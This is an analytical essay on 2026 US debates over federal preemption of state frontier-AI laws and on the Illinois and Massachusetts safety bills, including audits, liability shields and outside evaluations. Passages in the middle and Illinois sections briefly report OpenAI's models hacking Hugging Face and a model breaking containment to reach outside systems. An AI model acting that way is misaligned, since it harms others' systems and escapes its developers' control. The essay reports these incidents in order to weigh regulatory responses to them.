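Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but this failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and on December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365.

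The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration needed a court to strike a law down or a state to back down.

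The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado over its AI Act, which the state rewrote before any court ruled on it. In Utah, the White House opposed a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill closely resembled SB 53, with a similar revenue threshold and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a White House office told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent.

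In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a third approach. Under its proposed policy statement, existing federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's original AI Act, but only where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

The White House had sent Congress its own framework on March 20. Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* describes it as comparatively light. The White House advised against a new AI regulator and favoured existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would have kept some general laws and control over their own use of AI.

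The wording of such a law would matter a great deal, because a broad one could also block state rules that don't target frontier models. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a broad ban on state regulation of "AI development" could make Colorado's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions unenforceable.

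CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's "urgency", but his comment doesn't show what any individual member company thought of it. xAI's view is clearer because it cited White House orders against state-by-state regulation in its complaint against Colorado three weeks later.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would preempt state laws on how developers build AI models, but not laws on how people deploy and use them.

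Unlike the moratorium, the draft included substantial federal duties. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop the most powerful models would have had to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. California's SB 53 requires no audits, and its $1 million maximum penalty does not increase daily, so a developer that wanted the lightest available rule would have had good reason to prefer it.

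The draft would also have preempted laws that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named California's AB 2013, the training-data law xAI was fighting in court, and parts of a law requiring watermarks on AI content. A judge had refused to grant xAI an injunction against AB 2013, but the draft would have blocked the law anyway. That doesn't mean xAI supported the draft, which would also have subjected it to audits.

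Opponents doubted that anyone could separate building a model from using it. For example, if a state banned chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, the law would regulate how a product behaves in use. But a developer might need to retrain the model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year freeze in court.

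Others objected to any freeze. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, as rejecting any attempt to "tie the hands of states". The federal audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### Anthropic's conditions

Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In its Advanced AI Framework, published that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" against catastrophic risk.

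Anthropic accepts federal preemption only if it comes with a strong federal standard. Even then, it wants preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. It wants courts to resolve ambiguity in favour of the states, and people to keep their right to sue under state statutes and common law. Developers that complied with the federal law would get no immunity or safe harbour in return.

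These conditions would have ruled out the moratorium, the executive order and the White House's light standard. It is less clear whether they would have ruled out Obernolte and Trahan's draft, because Anthropic's "strongest measures" are hard to identify. Its framework recommended firm duties on disclosure and outside evaluation, but only listed options for stopping a dangerous model. Some were much stronger than others, and Anthropic said policymakers could begin with a lighter one. The conditions are demanding, but leaving this important part undefined gives Anthropic plenty of room to decide later whether a bill meets them.

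### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Meanwhile, OpenAI had found another way to get a national standard. In May 2026, Lehane told Politico that the company would work for similar frontier laws in several large states, which would "de facto create a national standard" (Bordelon 2026, *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). He called this "reverse federalism". The company claimed success in California and New York and was turning to Illinois.

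This approach relies on persuasion rather than preemption, since any state could still pass a stricter law. If California, New York and Illinois have much the same requirements, developers will probably apply them everywhere, and legislators in other states can copy a tested law. Congress might also find it easier to adopt a rule that large states already use.

Lehane wrote in July that states should agree on safety frameworks with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wanted federal experts, not states, to manage major national security risks and conduct highly technical reviews. His colleague Jason Kwon had made nearly the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024.

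OpenAI still wanted Congress to preempt the states eventually. Its June blueprint for a federal law called for preemption of state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" (quoted by Zvi, via the journalist Shakeel Hashim, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The blueprint proposed a federal framework similar to Illinois's frontier bill, SB 315, with mandatory federal testing of the most capable models. The testing centre would recommend safeguards but could not block a release.

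OpenAI's goal stayed much the same between 2025 and 2026, but its offer in return changed considerably. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership, and by June 2026 it accepted compulsory testing and audits. It also asked Congress to preempt a narrower set of laws than its complaint about "overly burdensome" state rules had suggested.

OpenAI's shift could reflect either a change of belief or a political defeat. The Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, and Bordelon described OpenAI's state campaign as a backup to the industry's failing push in Washington. A company that could no longer prevent state laws would naturally try to make them light and uniform. The shift came before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, so the hack can't have caused it, though it may have pushed the company further. Together, Forkast and Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative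 headwinds* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules while expanding its state lobbying team.

Reverse federalism also gives OpenAI a reason to oppose any state law that goes further than the others. When Massachusetts considered a stricter bill in 2026, OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement like Illinois's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

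### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills because as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. On July 23 they introduced the draft's frontier rules as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act.

The bill applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties increased with the developer's size. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not have preempted laws of general application, rules for people who deploy or use AI, or protections for minors.

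That would have taken much less power from the states than the moratorium, but the three areas were the core of SB 53. The federal government would have gained the power to halt the deployment of dangerous models, a power California doesn't have under SB 53.

A week before, Lehane had called the earlier discussion draft a "productive step forward" and considered many of its provisions worth supporting. His comments were encouraging but did not endorse the bill that followed. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, but that doesn't mean CCIA opposed it.

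Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed it. This is thin evidence, and without knowing what the disagreements were about, nobody can tell whether Anthropic wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day and called its policies "sensible". The draft was the best opportunity yet to compare the company's stated conditions with what it asked lawmakers to enact.

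The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. This was close to the FRONTIER Act. But the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out.

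The federal government could have blocked a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce Department officials would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators.

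The table compares the draft with the framework Anthropic had published in June.

| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for preemption | A federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Preemption without several of those measures |
| State power to suspend a model | Kept, unless Congress expressly took over that function | Removed for catastrophic risks |
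| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, with licensing and ratings as possibilities | Registration and self-certification |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Options included a missing evaluation or a finding of significant risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who could block it | Options included an agency acting directly or through a court | A court, at the Commerce Department's request |

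The most important change is in the grounds for blocking a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, but nobody knows of a group planning an attack. One of Anthropic's June options could have let the government seek a remedy on that finding alone. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would also have had to make its own case that the danger was imminent, and the developer could have replied that no attack was under way.

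### The critics' case

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, wrote that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. State courts have general powers to stop a defendant from causing harm, and Calvin read the draft as removing those powers for frontier models.

He also objected that the judge would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer and its users, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This objection may be less serious than it sounds. The Commerce Department would already have had to establish the risk of a catastrophe, and a judge who accepted its evidence would be unlikely to ignore it when balancing the harms. The department's difficulty would be establishing that risk in the first place.

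Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was kinder to the draft. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors better access to information and employing them continuously. Hashim praised its rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

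But Bullock thought the lack of licensing was a serious mistake. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. An evaluator known for difficult questions might then lose customers to one that asked fewer. Anthropic had described this danger in June and called it "evaluator shopping". It had suggested ratings and random assignment as remedies.

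Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, found the draft weaker than Anthropic's framework and in places weaker than existing state law, including in its reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covered. He argued that it should not have preempted any state law under the standard Anthropic set in June, and judging by the two documents, he was right.

Zvi suspected that Anthropic cared more about protecting itself from the government than about the government's ability to restrain everyone. Anthropic had reason to be wary, because US export controls had forced it to cut off access to two of its models from June 12 until July 1. Bullock also thought that someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

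Distrust of the executive could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide. It might also explain the lack of licensing, since a hostile official could refuse to license an evaluator the company had chosen. It doesn't explain as well why states should be stopped from suspending a model, since their authority is separate from the federal executive's. Someone worried that Washington would abuse its power should also worry that Washington would fail to use it, and might want California to be able to act. A company might reasonably fear fifty separate shutdown orders, but that is a business concern as well as a constitutional one.

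### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some measures the company wanted. He conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (also reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic wanted to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

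Zvi reproduces the statement with his objections. Cimino said the standard for blocking models shouldn't be so high that the government could never meet it, but he still thought a court should guard against abuse. He compared the proposed procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety. Zvi replied that in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

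Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion by noting that they came from California law. They did, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks a developer must plan for. The draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. The numbers are a high bar for government action to prevent a disaster, even though they are a low one for requiring a plan.

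His argument was stronger on the summer's incidents. The draft would have let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model, which even Zvi called a big improvement. It would also have required a report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Zvi therefore seems wrong that an incident like the Hugging Face hack "would not trigger anything" as far as reporting is concerned, though he may be right about the court's power to halt a model's use.

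Cimino also explained that some members of Congress would reject any bill that didn't constrain regulation. On this account, a federal law needed preemption to pass. That's a respectable reason to accept preemption as a compromise, but a less respectable reason to propose it at the start of a negotiation. The FRONTIER Act already contained preemption and gave the federal government stronger powers in return. Anthropic could have backed those powers and asked lawmakers to add its better rules on security and access.

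The promised revision counts in the company's favour, but it came after the leak. If Politico had not published the draft, a few congressional offices might have concluded from its wording that the developer best known for supporting regulation would ask for nothing stronger.

### Floor preemption after the elections

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027 and weakened the case for accepting preemption in exchange for a federal law. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

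At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill was still a proposal on December 1. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office, members will have to reintroduce it.

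Floor preemption can make it unclear whether a state law meets the federal minimum. For example, a federal law might require every frontier developer to report incidents within 15 days, while a state law requires reports within three days but exempts smaller developers. Because the state law would have a stricter deadline but narrower coverage, a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

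A federal floor would reduce the number of different rules less than companies want, because a developer could follow the federal law and still face stricter requirements in California and Massachusetts. Opposing a floor therefore isn't proof of bad faith.

### How much the patchwork argument proves

Differing state laws impose costs beyond duplicate reports, because developers also have to track bills and get legal advice on definitions that don't match. At a debate on December 1, Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports Schruers's warning that small businesses would suffer most.

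Complaints about the patchwork of state AI laws often combine very different laws. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Roughly 94% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption and on its assumptions about productivity. The estimate is of little use for judging the cost of sending a safety framework to three state governments.

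The frontier AI laws that states have passed are fairly similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, found that the most demanding proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A developer that already publishes the required documents faces some duplication, but does not have to train its models differently for each state.

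A company that objects only to duplication should accept one federal rule as strict as the strictest state rule it would replace, because that would remove the extra paperwork without removing any protection. Butler made a similar argument at the December debate, where he asked Congress to match the strongest state protections.

OpenAI failed this test in March 2025, when it offered a voluntary partnership. It did much better in its 2026 blueprint, where it accepted a federal law modelled on Illinois's, which includes outside audits. Anthropic passed in June with its published conditions, then failed on some points with the draft it gave to Congress. No comparable OpenAI bill has leaked, so it would be unfair to hold Anthropic to its framework while judging OpenAI by its blueprint alone.

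The test can't yet give a clear answer for Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Google asked for preemption in 2025, but its request doesn't show what federal duties it would accept now. Brad Smith's complaint about the patchwork of state laws doesn't show this for Microsoft either, nor does CCIA's campaign for any of its members. xAI's lawsuits show which state laws it opposes, but not what it would replace them with.

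Even a company that passes this test may be giving up little. It risks little by supporting a strict federal bill that Congress is unlikely to enact, and a rule that matches the strictest state law today may be too weak in three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" at the December debate. A company sincerely worried about catastrophe should therefore also want someone to be able to tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act would have given a federal agency broad power to do so, while Anthropic's draft gave it almost none.

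## Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026: liability, audits and outside evaluation

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts tried to go further than California's SB 53. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois, then both supported a third, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. By August they disagreed again, over a Massachusetts proposal to have outsiders regularly judge how dangerous each developer's models are.

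| Measure | Main provision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from liability for catastrophes | Testified for it, then disavowed the protection | Opposed | Back in committee in May |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Safety plans, audits and a ban on unreasonably dangerous models | No known position | Supported | Gave way to SB 315 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and yearly compliance audits | Supported | Supported | Signed on July 6 |
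| Massachusetts Senate provision | Compliance audits, plus an independent risk evaluation every 120 days | Objected | Supported | Passed the Senate on July 23; the House and governor had yet to agree on August 20 |

The reporting on the Illinois bills doesn't establish where Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI stood.

### The liability shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill would give developers of frontier models a liability shield against some lawsuits if they met certain conditions.

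The shield applied only to "critical harm", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield protected a developer from liability only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report when it released the model.

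The shield would have mattered most in negligence cases. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. Recklessness is harder to prove, because it usually means that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Suppose a developer's protocol included a poor test for knowledge of biological weapons, and the developer ran the test as promised, then released a model that helped a terrorist kill 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that a careful developer would have used a better test. Under SB 3444, they would also have had to show recklessness, for example by proving that the developer knew its test was inadequate.

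The threshold would have had the perverse effect of letting people seriously injured by a developer's carelessness sue for negligence if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100.

The conditions would also have been easy to meet. A developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it might have kept the shield even if it then neglected the monitoring it had promised. It needed no new protocol or report for a model it didn't reasonably expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. In 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had asked California to accept much the same alternatives.

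One can reasonably argue for limiting liability, since unlimited liability might discourage developers from releasing useful models. But the shield started at $1 billion of damage, and investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. A company worth that much could compensate the victims of many disasters that the shield would have covered.

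Nuclear power, the usual precedent for treating catastrophes differently, offers little support for SB 3444. Nuclear companies are liable for accidents regardless of intent and pay into insurance pools, which paid out about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 (PPC Land, 2026). SB 3444 would have left victims without a negligence claim and created no fund to pay them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

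### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for SB 3444 in April. According to PPC Land, which drew on reporting by Wired, she warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could work if they led towards a federal system. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

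A month later, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published parts of the testimony. She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path towards national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

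Her explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 required developers to publish their protocols and reports only if they wanted the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing of them, leaving little coordinated safety policy for OpenAI to support. Even if somebody else wrote the shield, OpenAI had testified for a bill whose main provision it now said it didn't want.

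In OpenAI's favour, it told Politico in mid-April that it wanted state laws to carry penalties similar to those in California and New York, so it was open to a tougher bill before it disavowed the shield. But by the time of the disavowal, Cunningham had written that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, so OpenAI was disavowing something it probably couldn't get. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

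The evidence shows that OpenAI was willing to accept the liability shield in April, but not how much the company wanted it. OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over a death linked to ChatGPT, but the shield would have applied only to much larger disasters.

### Anthropic's opposition and SB 3261

Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state and local governments, told Munis the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since victims could still have sued over recklessness and smaller harms, but he was right that the shield would have removed an important reason for developers to be careful.

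By opposing SB 3444, Anthropic was turning down legal protection that would have covered both it and OpenAI. Its opposition was also consistent with its 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which it had offered to share liability if a substandard protocol contributed to a catastrophe. But Anthropic risked little, since experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that 90% of the Illinoisans it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

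Anthropic's support for a rival bill, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, is more revealing. The bill was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to write a safety plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk". SB 53 sets no such minimum standard. SB 3261 would also have prohibited these developers from using or deploying a model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The official synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*, also lists outside audits and civil penalties.

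In 2024 Anthropic asked California to limit enforcement that came before any harm. Yet SB 3261, which it backed, contained a ban much like the one in SB 1047, which applied before anyone was hurt. Anthropic may have disliked that clause and expected legislators to remove it. But if OpenAI deserves blame for the shield in SB 3444, which it supported, Anthropic deserves some credit for the ban in SB 3261. The credit should be smaller than the blame, because the ban was one duty among many, while the shield was the main point of SB 3444.

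SB 3261 may also have suited Anthropic commercially. It required child safety plans from companies with at least $25 million in revenue whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. Those duties would probably have burdened OpenAI more than Anthropic, because ChatGPT has a mass audience.

### SB 315 and its compliance audits

In May both companies supported SB 315, also sponsored by Edly-Allen. Transformer traces it to SB 3261, though it took its title from another of her bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*. Most of SB 315's duties follow SB 53, and the computing and revenue thresholds are the same. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, but only the attorney general can enforce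 the law.

SB 315 was weaker than SB 3261 in important ways. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the Senate passed, dropped two provisions from the section on safety duties: a ban on using or deploying unreasonably dangerous models and a minimum standard for safety plans. Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. SB 3261 would have required a report when a loss of control showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt, so it might have covered the Hugging Face hack that July. SB 315 uses SB 53's definition, which probably wouldn't cover it.

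The main addition to California's model was a compliance audit. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its safety framework and the law's disclosure requirements. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

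The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, but the audit provisions don't entitle the attorney general to an unredacted copy.

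Critics doubted that anyone was ready to do these audits. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Legislators responded by tightening the qualifications. According to Shaw Local, the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. That concern is fair for a new profession, but it applies more to judging danger than to checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised. A start-up coalition complained about the cost, although the audits apply only to large frontier developers.

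The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House followed 110 to 0 (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026). Its enactment made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 before it passed. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed outside audits in a state bill. Build American AI, an arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, expressed support only after the bill passed. New York had dropped audits from its RAISE Act because of industry opposition, and California had removed them from SB 53.

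This was a real change for OpenAI, but Transformer called SB 315 "not a particularly burdensome bill" and took the two endorsements as a sign that the companies expected to comply without much trouble. The late amendments helped the companies by delaying the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarifying that the law created no civil liability. Shaw Local lists Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans among those whose requests and recommendations shaped the amendments, but doesn't say who asked for which change.

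With the liability shield gone and no new liability added, victims of an AI catastrophe in Illinois would have to rely on existing law. Anthropic helped resist a reduction in developers' liability, but the law it eventually supported didn't increase that liability.

### Massachusetts and the next step

The first version of the Massachusetts proposal was cautious. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes a bill that required safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue developers that broke the rules. It left the question of audits to a commission, which would consider whether outsiders should verify developers' compliance and assess whether they had adequately reduced catastrophic risks.

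The Massachusetts Senate did not wait for the commission. On July 23, it passed an economic development package that also covered housing and happy hours. An amendment had added yearly compliance audits and "in-depth, independent safety testing" every four months, according to the Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026).

The testing would be an independent risk evaluation, in which outsiders judge how dangerous a model is regardless of the developer's own framework. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that evaluators would assess the potential for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. They would do this at least once every 120 days, and their findings would be public. Massachusetts could not use the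 findings to halt AI development.

Governor Maura Healey's original package did not include these safeguards, and as of August 20 she and the House still had to agree to them.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted the state to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

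OpenAI's point about cybersecurity is a serious one. Transformer reported that about 50 partners had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities in critical software. If developers released such a model months late, attackers might find some of those vulnerabilities first. But Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos without releasing it to the public, so defenders can use a model even while its general release is delayed. Cybersecurity models are also among those that most need an outside check, because they can help attackers.

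The likely delay depends on whether developers would have to wait for an evaluation before each release. The Massachusetts Senate's summary describes testing on a fixed schedule and doesn't mention such a wait. Developers might still delay a model for fear of what an evaluator would publish about it, but then the rule would be making them more careful, as its supporters intended.

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

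Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that makes sure the brake lights and windshield wipers work. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

His comparison of the Illinois audit to a car inspection makes the audit sound stronger than it is. A car inspector checks the brake lights against a state standard, but Illinois sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so the auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed its own rules.

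Suppose a developer's framework requires it to give its model a written quiz on biological weapons, and to add extra safeguards if the model scores above 80%. The model scores 75%, so the developer releases it without those safeguards. An auditor confirms that the developer gave the quiz, recorded the score and followed its rule. An independent evaluator then has biologists work with the model and finds that it can guide an amateur through the hardest steps of making a weapon. The auditor's finding is still correct, even though the model is dangerous.

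Audits can also reveal problems that evaluators would miss. A model might pass every test while its developer leaves the weights poorly protected against theft or ignores its own procedure for approving releases. A developer that neglects these safeguards for a harmless model may also neglect them for a dangerous one, so Massachusetts had good reason to require both audits and outside evaluations.

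| | Compliance audit in Illinois | Independent risk evaluation proposed in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The developer's conduct, records and internal controls | The model's potential to contribute to a catastrophe |
| Standard they apply | The developer's own framework and the law's disclosure duties | The evaluators' own assessment of the danger |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
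| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The findings |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |
| Likely main costs | Fees and staff time | Fees, staff time, possible delays and damaging findings |

An evaluation every 120 days seems reasonable given how quickly developers release models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. At that pace, a developer would release two or three models between evaluations and eight or nine between yearly audits. A yearly evaluation could therefore describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

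The cost is harder to judge without reliable prices for either kind of review, but invented figures can show what would matter most. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and each evaluation costs $5 million. A developer in Massachusetts would then pay for one audit and about three evaluations a year:

$2 million + (3 × $5 million) = $17 million

This would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was more than $47 billion in May. If an evaluation delayed a release by two weeks and the company lost 5% of its revenue during that time, the delay would cost about $90 million. The largest developers' objections to the evaluations are therefore more likely to be about delay or what the evaluators might find than about the fees.

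A published finding could also affect lawsuits. If an evaluator had warned that a model could help make a biological weapon and the developer kept selling it, victims of an attack could use the warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. That might prove recklessness, which even SB 3444's shield would not have covered. Developers would therefore have had reason to take the findings seriously, even though Massachusetts couldn't have used them to halt development.

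### Where the agreement ended

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that outsiders should check whether developers keep their promises. They disagreed over a state's proposal that outsiders should also regularly make and publish their own judgments about whether a model was dangerous.

OpenAI's complaint about inconsistency can't fully explain this. SB 315 had already departed from California's law by adding audits. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the start-up coalition that opposed the audits, told legislators that they broke the principle of having three states follow the same framework. OpenAI supported the bill anyway, so it would accept some inconsistency for a yearly audit, but not for evaluations every 120 days.

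The business-model explanation fits that choice well, because an audit doesn't affect a developer's products, while a bad evaluation could delay a model or frighten its customers. It fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from Claude, so it should fear a damaging report about its models more than Google does, since Google earns most of its revenue from advertising.

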